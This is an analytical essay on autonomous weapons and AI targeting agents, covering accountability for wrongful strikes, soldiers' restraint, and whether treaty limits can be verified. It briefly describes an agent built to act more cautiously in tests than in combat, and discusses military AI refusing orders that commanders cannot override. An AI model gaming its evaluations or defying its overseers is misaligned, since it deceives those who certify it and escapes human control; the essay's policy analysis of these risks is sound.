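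The importance of having someone to blame depends on what kind of wrongful strikes the agent would replace. In the reference case they are mistakes about targets, and human crews who make such mistakes often haven't committed a crime. Suppose investigators would find someone to blame for a quarter of the human team's wrongful strikes and for none of the agent's. Over 1,000 attacks, the team would make 40 wrongful strikes, with someone to blame for 10 of them, while the agent would make 20 with nobody to blame. Sparrow's argument favors the team, but anyone who prefers the team on those grounds has to think that having someone to blame for 10 strikes is worth 20 additional wrongful strikes.

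### How human errors are punished

The 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz is a useful test of whether human involvement brings accountability in practice. In *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Drake describes how the actions of many people contributed to the attack. The gunship left early without its list of protected sites. When the coordinates it received led to an empty field, the crew looked for a building that resembled the target. Senior officials approved the new location without the required check against their own list, and ground troops confirmed it without seeing it. Twelve minutes into the 29-minute attack, staff at an air base learned that the building was a hospital, but the firing continued.

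The military's internal investigation found no war crime and no need for criminal prosecution. It did not attribute the failures to any one person. The military disciplined 16 service members, but only administratively. General Joseph Votel, who then led US Central Command, said the military had made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families. The charity that ran the hospital wanted an independent international inquiry, but the United States relied on its own investigation.

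Kunduz led to some blame, some payments and a partial explanation, but no finding of criminal guilt. Responsibility was spread this thinly without an autonomous weapon, which weakens any argument that contrasts AI agents with a world in which people are reliably held accountable for their mistakes.

Sparrow's premise requires only that someone *can* be held responsible, so this case doesn't refute his argument. Investigators could ask each official why nobody checked the list, and each official could have acted differently. If an agent had picked out the building, investigators would have had one fewer person to ask, although the officials who skipped the check would still have been at fault.

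Drake proposes a sliding scale instead of Sparrow's absolute rule. Lawyers would weigh a weapon's expected military advantage against the difficulty of assigning responsibility for its errors, much as they weigh advantage against civilian harm under the proportionality rule. If nobody can define the point at which the difficulty becomes too great, Drake would ban work on autonomous weapons until someone can. Drake's scale, like the proportionality rule, has no common unit for the things being weighed.

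### Making the state pay

International law already holds states responsible for the conduct of their armed forces without requiring a guilty individual. In the Mekele award, for example, the arbitrators held Eritrea liable although the pilots were never identified. But a state owes reparation only if it breached the law. If an agent's mistake was reasonable and the force took all feasible precautions, the state may have committed no breach and may owe the victims nothing.

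Crootof's proposal for "war torts" addresses this problem. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can award damages. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Crootof argued that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war caused by autonomous weapons, even when no individual is criminally responsible. A broader version, published in 2022, would also make states pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks, whatever weapon caused it.

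The broader version, under which a force pays for every wrongful strike, would also give the force a financial reason to keep improving an agent that already meets the limit. If the force paid only when it exceeded a limit of 3 wrongful strikes in 100, it would save nothing by improving the agent from 2 in 100 to 1.

War torts would fill the gap in compensation, and the claims process could also require an explanation. But they can't provide a person to blame, and a rich state might treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war. They also require states to accept a court or claims body that can rule against them, which few attacking states have wanted to do.

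### The person placed to take the blame

Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but expects armies to drop the requirement as combat speeds up and enemies jam the links between weapons and their operators. Sparrow also noted in 2007 that a version of the problem remains even when a human approves the attack. A fighter pilot may rely on software that turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible for shooting. Commanders are in the same position when they rely on agents that only advise.

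A human operator can take the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this role, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of the cases in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who suddenly had to fly an aircraft that normally flew itself.

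An article in The Cove describes a hypothetical military version. An Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorize a strike that an ally's model recommends with a confidence of 0.94. Allied staff whom the commander has never met spent 16 hours building the target file, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article says commanders must take responsibility for recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". The strike goes well in the story, but if it had hit a wedding, investigators would have found the commander's name on the authorization.

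A practical way to tell whether an officer is responsible for an approval or merely signed it is to ask what another careful officer would have done in the same position. If a careful officer would probably have refused, because the video showed children or the agent was known to fail at dusk, the officer who approved deserves blame. If no careful officer could have spotted the mistake in 90 seconds, the blame belongs to whoever higher up decided that 90 seconds was enough. The officer may still owe investigators an honest account of what happened.

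Procedures can make the human approver's role more meaningful. The Cove suggests a second approver for risky strikes, a record of the model and the checks behind each strike, and a script of questions for the legal officer, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. The record would help investigators however quickly strikes were approved. But in the imagined case, there would be only six seconds for each of the script's five questions.

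The campaign group Stop Killer Robots goes further in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), arguing that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This argument is persuasive about blame, since people shouldn't be blamed for what they couldn't affect, but less persuasive about compensation, which a state can owe even when nobody controlled the weapon.

### Accountability under an outcome standard

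An outcome standard moves most of the responsibility away from the person who approves a strike and toward the people who decide that the agent is good enough. It would need a named person or body for each task, along these lines:

| Task | Who should do it | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Set the error limit | Ministers or legislators, in public | A limit that is too lax |
| Certify the agent | Testers independent of the program | Approval on weak evidence |
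| Use the agent | The commander | Use outside the approved conditions |
| Stop its use | An official outside the operation | Delay after the limit is passed |
| Compensate victims | The state, which can recover money from a manufacturer that hid a defect | Unpaid claims |

This arrangement has an advantage over human approval because these people have weeks to decide instead of seconds. Sparrow's point about programmers also applies to manufacturers. A manufacturer that discloses an agent's limits passes responsibility for accepting them to the buyer, so a certificate should state those limits.

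The duty to stop is the hardest to put into practice. Suppose testers certified an agent at 2 wrongful strikes in 100, and an official must suspend it if investigators find 10 or more wrongful strikes in any sample of 200 strikes. An agent that still performed as certified would fail this test less than 1 time in 100, while one whose error rate had tripled would fail about 3 times in 4.

But investigators need time to establish which strikes were wrongful. At the pace of US strikes in the war with Iran, a force would carry out about 20,000 more strikes during a two-month investigation. If the agent's rate of wrongful strikes had risen to 6 in 100, about 1,200 would be wrongful, roughly 800 more than at the certified rate. The official therefore needs the power to suspend the agent on credible early reports, and enough independence to use that power during a battle.

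Even if everyone does their job, an agent that stays within its limit will still kill some people wrongfully. Their relatives would receive money and an explanation, but they would have nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller can accept that result, but for Sparrow it makes the weapon wrong to use.

### The rule in the UN draft

Under the December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons, because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States must ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command, and must have effective internal ways to investigate incidents. They should also provide training and understandable interfaces. States changed the text before adopting a report on September 4, 2026, but kept its measures on responsibility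 and accountability in some form, according to the group's chair in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

The rule prevents a general from blaming the software. It is also consistent with the view that commanders are responsible for fielding a system, since it covers "decisions with regard to" these weapons and not only the decision to fire. But it doesn't specify which human is responsible when a developer, a tester and a commander each made a reasonable choice and a family was still killed, so Sparrow could accept the rule and still conclude that nobody is to blame.

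The duty to explain in the December text is also not very demanding. A draft from the summer of 2026 went further by calling for traceability and explainability, and the ICRC urged states to keep both. Both would help investigators reconstruct what a weapon did, but the investigations would be internal, as in Kunduz.

The text's legal force is also unsettled. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said for the record that it understood the references to control and human judgment to create no new legal standards. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that states agreed in November only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. The December text contains no separate right to compensation, so a state could investigate its own strike, find that everyone had acted lawfully, and owe the victims' families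 nothing under the text.

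## Human restraint beyond what the law requires

Nobody is held accountable for killing an enemy soldier lawfully, and the law permits a great deal of killing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) treats enemy combatants as lawful targets even when they are asleep, relaxing or queuing for a meal, unless surrender, capture or serious wounds have put them out of the fight. But the law never obliges a soldier to attack such people, and some soldiers choose not to. An AI agent tested only for legal errors could therefore get a perfect score while killing people whom a human would have spared.

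### The man holding up his trousers

The philosopher Michael Walzer collected stories of five soldiers who declined to shoot an unguarded enemy. One was the writer George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War and saw a half-dressed man run along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but he did not shoot this man because he was "visibly a fellow-creature". Walzer accepts that the rules of war allow soldiers to kill a man who is bathing or smoking a cigarette. He still thinks these refusals reflect what is fundamental to those rules, because the soldiers recognized that an enemy's life is worth as much as their own.

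Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, base an argument against autonomous weapons on these stories. They assume that the weapons obey the law at least as well as soldiers do, but argue that the weapons could still routinely use all the force the law allows against every lawful target. Suppose the crew of a rocket launcher are washing in a river some distance from it. An officer might destroy the launcher and leave the crew alone, whereas an agent with orders to attack launchers and their crews would attack both.

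Part of this argument concerns how many people die, and evidence could refute that part. The rest concerns a soldier's freedom to refuse for any reason, even a whim, which Shany and Shereshevsky value because it means that nobody's death is settled in advance. They accept that if a weapon reduced suffering dramatically, this could outweigh the loss of that freedom, but they don't say whether halving wrongful strikes, as in the reference case, would be enough.

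### A duty to consider each case

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, treat discretion as a duty. They take the idea from administrative law, which governs how officials use their power over individuals. For example, a city official who can grant exemptions from a parking ban has to consider each request, so the official may not decide in advance to refuse them all.

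*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (Lieblich, 2016), a talk to UN experts, explained why this should apply in war. Older laws of war treated a country's citizens as part of the enemy, which left no room for individual treatment. Most wars now are between a state and an armed group, often in a place where no accountable government protects civilians. The attacker decides those civilians' fate, so it holds power much like a government's. Lieblich therefore reads the duty of "constant care" in Article 57 as a duty to keep exercising discretion until the last moment before firing. A weapon that runs on pre-programmed algorithms can't do that, because people fixed its responses beforehand.

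Lieblich gives two reasons for the duty. One is respect for the individual, which also underlies the dignity argument. The other is that nobody can foresee every complicated situation, so decisions made in advance will turn out badly in the long run, even if some go well.

Lieblich argues that it isn't enough for the programmers and the commander to have exercised discretion earlier. If the commander can't predict what the weapon will do, the decision to launch it didn't really cover the case, and a weapon whose actions can be predicted exactly is too simple to apply the law in complex surroundings. Programming the weapon to stop in difficult cases doesn't help either, since recognizing a difficult case itself takes discretion. A bullet can't be called back, but circumstances rarely change before it lands. Landmines can wait for years, and Lieblich sees this as an objection to them.

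The argument fits the weapons people imagined in 2016 better than it fits agents built on language models. Lieblich limits it to machines without "human-like metacognition", roughly the ability to reflect on one's own thinking. A language-model agent may lack that too, but it can respond to facts that nobody foresaw, such as a report that the launcher's crew are bathing. How well it decides is then a question for testing. Administrative law also generally lets officials follow a policy if they remain willing to consider exceptions. An agent that followed a policy and referred unusual cases to an officer might come close to meeting the duty, if it could reliably identify them.

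The case for this duty is also weaker for enemy soldiers than for civilians. Lieblich argues that soldiers are legitimate targets because they presumably pose a threat, so someone must at least check that a particular soldier has not surrendered. But he acknowledges that the law has traditionally made soldiers targets because of their status alone. On that view, nobody has a duty to deliberate further before attacking the bathing crew.

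### The ICRC's guidance on necessary force

The ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) came closer to making restraint a legal requirement. According to this guidance, force against a lawful target must not exceed what is "actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose". No treaty states this limit as a general rule. The ICRC derived it from two principles behind the law of war: military necessity, which permits only the force that a legitimate aim requires, and humanity, which forbids suffering that serves no such aim.

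One of the ICRC's examples is an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who radios targeting information to an attacking air force. This person is probably taking a direct part in the fighting and so has lost protection from attack. But if the other side firmly controls the area, its troops may be able to arrest the person without additional risk to themselves or bystanders. The ICRC does not expect troops to take additional risks to capture an armed enemy alive, and it thinks the principle will seldom make a difference in a large battle between organized armies.

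Even so, key states and commentators largely rejected the guidance, according to Shany and Shereshevsky. The experts whom the ICRC consulted were divided. One group would allow lethal force only where capture was impossible, while another denied that the law of war contains any duty to capture. W. Hays Parks, a former senior US Army lawyer, called this part of the guidance "legally incorrect" in the title of a published critique. The legal scholar Ryan Goodman later defended a limited duty to capture, and Michael Schmitt replied that no such duty exists.

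The ICRC did have some support from a court, though the ruling concerned civilians, not regular soldiers. In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court held that forces may not attack a civilian who is taking part in hostilities if they can use less harmful means, but that they need not arrest the person when doing so would put soldiers at too much risk.

The ICRC's guidance would not protect everyone spared by the soldiers Walzer describes. The man Orwell chose not to shoot was probably carrying a message to an officer, and Orwell had no way to capture him. Shooting him could have served a military purpose, so sparing him went beyond what even the ICRC's contested rule requires.

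### Mercy, fear and revenge

Heller thinks critics of autonomous weapons consider soldiers' good emotions but overlook the bad ones. Soldiers who can feel pity can also feel panic and anger, and the US Army's survey of troops in Iraq linked anger to the mistreatment of noncombatants. Heller concludes that these emotions do far more harm in combat than compassion does good. He adds that compassion has little effect on soldiers who kill from a distance and can't prevent mistakes. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

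He also cites a monitoring project that in 2023 listed 20 conflicts in which attackers were intentionally killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. These figures show how often human compassion fails, but they are weaker evidence for replacing soldiers with machines, because many massacres are policy and a government that wants one could order its AI agents to carry it out. Heller replies that engineers could program a weapon never to attack anyone it identifies as a civilian, but this would help only if the government left the rule in place.

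Mercy toward enemy soldiers can also get people killed. In another of Walzer's stories, British soldiers at Anzio in Italy during the Second World War saw a German enjoying the spring weather and scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant objected that the man would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller adds that a soldier who escapes may kill later, and that an army whose soldiers often refused to shoot would lose. He is right that mercy has risks, but his objection is weaker when the force can capture the people it spares.

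### How often soldiers hold their fire

The best-known estimate comes from S. L. A. Marshall, an American journalist and army historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he claimed that only 15 to 20 percent of infantrymen fired their weapons in battle, which he attributed to a natural resistance to killing. If he were right, replacing soldiers with AI agents would remove a great deal of restraint.

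Marshall's evidence is very poor. History News Network quotes the army historian Roger Spiller, who found that Marshall's systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention". *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (Chambers, 2003) draws on an interview with Frank Brennan, a former lieutenant who escorted Marshall to interviews with soldiers in Korea in 1953. Brennan recalled Marshall asking small groups open-ended questions and taking few notes. Firing came up only incidentally, and Marshall did not ask every man whether he had fired. Chambers concluded that the famous figure was "probably a guess".

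Even an accurate figure for how many soldiers fired would not have shown that the rest held back out of mercy. *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (Engen, 2011) lists other reasons for not firing, including fear, exhaustion, the lack of a visible target and orders to wait. The Canadian army trained its infantry to hold their fire until it would be effective, partly to avoid revealing their positions. In wartime questionnaires, Canadian officers who commented on the amount of rifle fire typically complained that there was too much. History News Network's *Historian analyzes Second World War surveys* reports Engen's finding that the vast majority of Canadian infantrymen took an active part in firefights. *Killing for their Country* (Engen, 2012) found little support in biology, psychology or military history for an innate resistance to killing.

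Heller's figure has a similar weakness. He writes that nearly 90 percent of soldiers will kill in combat when the law allows it, but the statistic he cites in his footnote is that 90 percent of soldiers in Vietnam shot at the enemy. Soldiers who shoot back in a firefight might still spare a man in a river.

None of these works measures the share of safe, lawful opportunities to kill that soldiers decline, which would be useful to know. Individual stories can't establish it, because people tend to record unusual cases and soldiers' motives are often mixed. Orwell, for example, admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed at that distance. Soldiers clearly show mercy sometimes, but it is unclear whether they do so often enough to affect the number of deaths in a war. Armed forces could now study this by sampling drone videos in which crews watched a lawful target and did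 not attack, then asking the crews why.

### Counting avoidable lawful deaths

An outcome standard could include restraint if regulators counted lawful deaths that a force could have avoided. The ICRC's guidance suggests testing whether the force could have achieved the same purpose by capture or another less harmful means, without additional risk to its troops or to civilians.

In this invented example, a human team and two versions of an agent each carry out 1,000 attacks, with the same numbers of wrongful strikes as in the reference case. Each wrongful strike kills one civilian. The team and both versions also each encounter 100 enemy soldiers whom they could safely capture. The team captures 30 and kills the rest. One version of the agent uses all the force the law allows. The other has instructions to hold its fire when capture is possible, and it recognizes that capture is possible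 in 60 of the 100 cases.

| | Civilians killed wrongfully | Avoidable lawful deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| Agent that uses all lawful force | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Agent with instructions to hold fire | 20 | 40 | 60 |

If only legal errors count, the two versions of the agent tie and both beat the team. If avoidable lawful deaths count as much as legal errors, the unrestrained agent does slightly worse than the team. But if a civilian's wrongful death counts twice as much as an avoidable lawful death, the unrestrained agent is ahead again, with a weighted total of 140 against the team's 150. Someone therefore has to choose the weights before ranking the options.

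Reviewers would also have to judge what would have happened if the force had not fired, though they could limit the count to the clearest cases. According to the ICRC, nobody at its meetings claimed that forces could lawfully kill a person where there was manifestly no military necessity, so even experts who disagreed about a duty to capture had some common ground. The standard would also need to count the harm done by enemies left free, because otherwise an agent that never fired would score best.

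A force could also improve its score without sparing anyone. A drone can't take prisoners, so an army that replaced its infantry with drones could truthfully report that capture was impossible in nearly every case. Regulators would have to ask whether the army could have sent soldiers. Since the ICRC doesn't require troops to take additional risks to capture an armed enemy, the army could often justify sending drones instead.

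### Restraint as a setting

Headquarters already restrict force through rules of engagement, as General McChrystal did when he tightened the limits on airstrikes in Afghanistan. They could give an agent similar rules, such as a ban on attacking sleeping soldiers unless a commander confirms the need. The rule would still apply the day after an ambush, when soldiers may want revenge, and testers could check that the agent followed it. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that an agent that could show such restraint would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build one.

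Replacing soldiers with AI agents built to show restraint would still remove a safeguard, because a government could switch off that restraint in every copy of the agent overnight. If it ordered thousands of soldiers to show no mercy, at least a few might refuse. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard consider whether a military AI should itself refuse orders that appear unlawful or even immoral. But a refusal that commanders couldn't override would be hard to reconcile with the White House's demand that military AI be steerable and controllable.

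A setting also works best for situations that someone has foreseen, and no headquarters would have written a rule about sparing half-dressed soldiers. An agent built on a language model might extend a general instruction to such a case, but an enemy who learned the instruction could exploit it by sending fighters out half-dressed. Shany and Shereshevsky add that even a merciful agent would be following a script. If restraint matters because someone could freely have chosen otherwise, an agent could not replace it, however often it spared people.

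They are less worried about agents that only advise, because an officer who trusts an agent's identification of a lawful target remains free to spare that person. That freedom depends on what the officer sees. Orwell held his fire because of a detail that had no legal significance. An agent that summarized the scene as "enemy combatant, 94 percent" would have left that detail out. To preserve this kind of restraint, a force would have to show its officers the scene itself and give them time to look at it.

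## Which commitments other states can verify

An army can promise that its agents will hold their fire when they could safely spare an enemy, but the enemy can't see whether the agents are set to do so. Most promises about military AI have this weakness. Verification means checking whether another state keeps a promise, using evidence that doesn't depend on trusting that state. Without it, a general who suspects that the other side has dropped its slow human reviews will be tempted to drop them too.

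A government could promise under an outcome standard that its agent makes fewer than 3 wrongful strikes in every 100 attacks, or under a human-involvement requirement that a person approves each attack. States have already tried numerical limits on mines and cluster munitions, with poor results, so an error rate may not be easier to check than human approval just because it is a number.

### Failure rates for mines and cluster munitions

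Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement on landmines, belongs to the same UN convention under which states discuss autonomous weapons. It sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At most 10 percent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that makes it inert, and at most 1 mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If 100 of 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the backup therefore has to disable at least 99 of them.

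Checking these figures requires testing many mines. To support the claim that no more than 1 in 1,000 still work after 120 days, testers would need to choose about 3,000 at random from the stockpile and find that none still worked by then. The protocol provides for annual reports and consultations, but not for inspectors to run such a test. Its rule on detectability is much easier to check. An anti-personnel mine must give a metal detector at least as strong a signal as 8 grams of iron would, so anyone with one mine and a suitable detector can test the design.

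In June 2008, the Pentagon set its own limit on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. After 2018, US forces would no longer use any that left more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. In November 2017, the Pentagon dropped that deadline and let commanders keep using older munitions until it had enough replacements. Other governments could complain but had no agreement to enforce. When the United States sent cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023, the Pentagon put their failure rate at no more than 2.35 percent but did not publish the tests behind the figure.

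States that negotiated the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008 avoided failure rates. The treaty bans cluster munitions, and its definition leaves out certain weapons only if they have all of these features:

- fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- a weight of more than 4 kilograms for each submunition;
- a design that lets each one detect and engage a single target;
- an electronic self-destruct mechanism in each one;
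- an electronic feature that deactivates each one if it does not explode.

An inspector could open one shell, count the submunitions and weigh them. Their number and weight don't guarantee that a weapon is reliable, but the treaty accepts this rougher measure of danger because outsiders can check it. The United States, Russia and China remain outside the treaty even though its rule is easy to check.

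### The M85 in Lebanon

Negotiators distrusted failure rates partly because of the M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism. Its supporters cited it as proof that engineers could make cluster munitions safe, since tests had put its failure rate at around 1 percent or less. Israel used it in southern Lebanon in 2006. Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined strike sites there for the aid group Norwegian People's Aid and estimated in *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007) that about 10 percent of the bomblets had failed.

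The tests may have been honest. Test ranges are usually flat, hard and clear, while bomblets in Lebanon fell among trees, on slopes and on soft soil. When Britain withdrew older types, it kept its own M85s as acceptable, but it gave them up during the treaty negotiations in May 2008.

The investigators could measure the bomblets' failure rate because an unexploded bomblet stays on the ground until someone finds it. If a shell carries 49 bomblets and a clearance team finds 5 unexploded, the failure rate for that shell is about 10 percent, whatever the manufacturer claims. An agent's error rate would be harder to measure, because the crater from a wrongful strike doesn't show whether the agent misidentified the target, an analyst supplied old data or a commander ignored a warning. Investigators would also have to count the correct strikes, and the attacker may be the only party that knows how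 many there were.

### Checking an agent's error rate

A rival state that wanted to check a limit of 3 wrongful strikes in 100 would first have to agree with the other state on what counts as wrongful. The two states would then need test cases with known answers. Realistic cases would include images from the other state's military sensors, which would show the rival what those sensors can detect. The test results would be even more sensitive, because they would show the rival how to fool the agent.

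A comparative limit would require even more disclosure. If a government promised that its agent makes fewer errors than its best human team, it would also have to reveal how often that team is wrong.

A test result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. The states could record the approved software's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors would still have to check that the software on machines in the field matches the hash, and an agent's memory can change its behavior while the model file stays the same. Distinguishing the reference agent's performance from the best human team's takes about 1,100 simulated attacks for each. If the developer replaced the model every month, testers would have to run the agent through about 13,200 attacks a year.

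A developer can also build a product to pass the test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected when a laboratory was testing their emissions and ran the engines more cleanly during the test. American researchers had helped expose the problem by measuring emissions on the road. A government could submit an agent that behaves more cautiously on a test range than in combat, and its rival would have no comparable way to check the agent in real use until a war began.

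### Checking that a human approved

States can promise human approval without agreeing on an error rate, but the approval itself leaves almost no outward trace. A drone looks and flies the same whether an officer or a program approved its target. A permission setting can be all that keeps an advisory agent from firing, so a force could honestly require approval in peacetime and remove the requirement from every copy of the agent on the first night of a war. By contrast, a state that breaks a limit on missiles has to build and store more of them, which takes time and can show up on satellite images.

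Radio links provide a little evidence of whether a person approved an attack. If a drone attacks after its enemy has jammed every link to it, nobody approved the attack at the last moment, but an officer may have selected the target before the jamming began. A working link is even weaker evidence, because it could carry an approval, a video feed or nothing important.

Inspectors can use the pace of attacks to expose some false claims about human review. Suppose a force carries out 340 strikes a day and inspectors learn that only two officers review them, each working eight hours. The officers have less than three minutes per strike on average, so a claim that each target gets ten minutes of review must be false. This check can't confirm that review is careful, because a force with a hundred reviewers could still let them approve targets without looking.

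### Logs, inspections and shared tests

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a treaty on autonomous weapons, proposed a way to verify human approval in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). A state would record each engagement, including what the operator saw and the command the operator gave. It would keep the record secret but promptly give a treaty organization the record's hash. If an attack later came into question, inspectors could ask for the record and use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it since.

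This method helps protect military secrets, because the hash reveals nothing about the images or tactics in the record. It also lets inspectors check a sample of the records. If 5 percent of a unit's 1,000 records were false, a random sample of 60 would have at least a 95 percent chance of including one, although inspectors would still have to recognize it as false. They could look for unlogged attacks by comparing the number of records with the number of strike sites visible from satellites.

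A hash can show that a record has not changed, but not that it was true to begin with. A force could have a script press the approval button, or log the name of an officer who was asleep. Even a genuine record shows only that an officer had the video open for two minutes, and the officer may not have watched it.

Inspectors could also visit command posts to examine staffing, training, consoles and written rules. These visits could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access rules, which let a state cover sensitive equipment while inspectors check compliance. Visits would make it harder to fake human review, because the force would have to train and house reviewers it did not use. They would not stop anyone from changing a permission setting after the inspectors left.

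Incident reports require the least intrusion. Under a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, the US and Soviet navies exchanged information about dangerous encounters and met every year to review them. That worked partly because both navies were present at each encounter and could contradict a false account. When an AI agent misidentifies a truck, its own side may be the only one that knows, so a state could leave the error out of its reports.

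Limits on an agent's targets, area and duration are easiest to verify when hardware enforces them. A drone that carries one warhead can make only one attack. If it flies at 100 kilometers per hour and has fuel for 30 minutes, it can't attack anything more than 50 kilometers from its launch point. But a circle with that radius covers about 7,900 square kilometers. If a commander promised to keep the drone within 5 kilometers of the launch point, which would cover a hundredth of that area, only software would enforce the limit.

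| Measure | What another state observes | How a state could cheat | What it reveals to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident logs | Hashes at the time, selected records later | Leave strikes out or fake the approval | Images and tactics in the selected records |
| Inspection of procedures | Staff, equipment and rules on the day | Change the settings afterwards | How the force organizes its targeting |
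| Joint test range | Errors on agreed cases | Submit a different version or tune it to the test | The agent's weaknesses |
| Incident reports | Failures that the other state admits | Leave failures out | Weaknesses and embarrassing mistakes |
| Limits on targets, area and duration | Hardware, wreckage and strike sites | Loosen software limits, or claim that a person chose the target | The weapon's sensors and range |

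The best combination would probably be physical limits, backed by logs for the strikes that inspectors can see. Physical limits would still work if relations broke down, while the other measures depend on a state's cooperation. None of these measures produces a trustworthy error rate during a war. They also do little about agents that only advise, which have no warhead or fuel tank to limit and may run on ordinary servers.

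A rule that allows no exceptions is easier to enforce than a limit on the error rate. If a treaty banned autonomous weapons from targeting people, one proven case would establish a breach. Under a limit of 3 wrongful strikes in 100, a single wrongful strike would not show that a state had exceeded the limit.

### What states decided in November 2026

The Review Conference of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026. According to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the participants agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. They did not commit to binding rules, so the accord's legal form remains undecided. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

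Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules for these weapons. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Of these, 66 were parties to the convention, just over half of all parties.

Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes how the final text took shape. A clear majority first backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Supporters then made concessions to win over Russia and the United States. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half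 past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but his account is much more specific about Russia. Much of the account concerns closed meetings, and the only explanation it gives from either government is secondhand. Russia's head of delegation reportedly insisted that the delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

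Both governments had set out their views in September at a preparatory meeting. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript, records the discussion. Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It considered human control important for complying with the law of war, but wanted to leave the "specific forms and methods" of control to each state. Under that approach, no state could accuse another of using the wrong kind of human control, so there would be nothing to verify.

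The United States wanted more work on how existing law applies to these weapons and on when states should review modified ones. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they meet their legal obligations, which it called a "confidence building and transparency measure". India similarly wanted a forum for comparing national practice. States could learn from such exchanges how to organize human review or run realistic tests, but they can't use them to verify compliance, because each state chooses what to disclose.

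Austria argued at the same meeting that another mandate only for discussion would settle none of the outstanding issues. South Africa also asked for a clear mandate to negotiate. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument but was open to combining binding rules with political commitments. This mix would suit verification fairly well, because states could make the easily checked limits binding and report on the rest as political commitments.

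In its August working paper, the ICRC, which wants a treaty, gave a practical reason for limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A bus that carries troops in the morning may be a civilian bus again by the time a weapon strikes it, whereas a tank remains a military object. The limit would also be easier for outsiders to check, because they can recognize a destroyed tank in a photograph but can't tell from a burned bus who was using it that day.

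### What outsiders could check in the UN text

States have favored limits on autonomous weapons for several years. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the expert group's 2023 report called on states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The group's later draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), added a limit on the number of engagements a weapon can carry out by itself. These are the limits outsiders could best verify, at least where the hardware sets them.

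However, the negotiators removed one of the most useful limits, the restriction to objects that are military by nature. According to the ICRC, it was in the December draft but was gone by July. The version the group adopted in September was also weaker in other ways. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of some guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. France listed subjects that still needed work, including the technical features of tests, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, and legal reviews of modified systems.

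These gaps affect both standards. A requirement to test weapons gives rivals little assurance if they don't know what the tests involved, and neither does a requirement for human control if each state defines control for itself. The July draft also required traceability, according to the ICRC. That would be valuable if it led states to keep detailed records of each engagement, because a tamper-evident log requires such records.

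How the weapons are defined also affects verification. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained on September 4 that the text covers systems based on what they are "capable of" doing, not what they were designed to do. A rival can examine a weapon's capability more easily than its designer's intentions. But if a software update can let a remotely controlled drone choose its own targets, an inspector who examined it last month may not know what it can do today.

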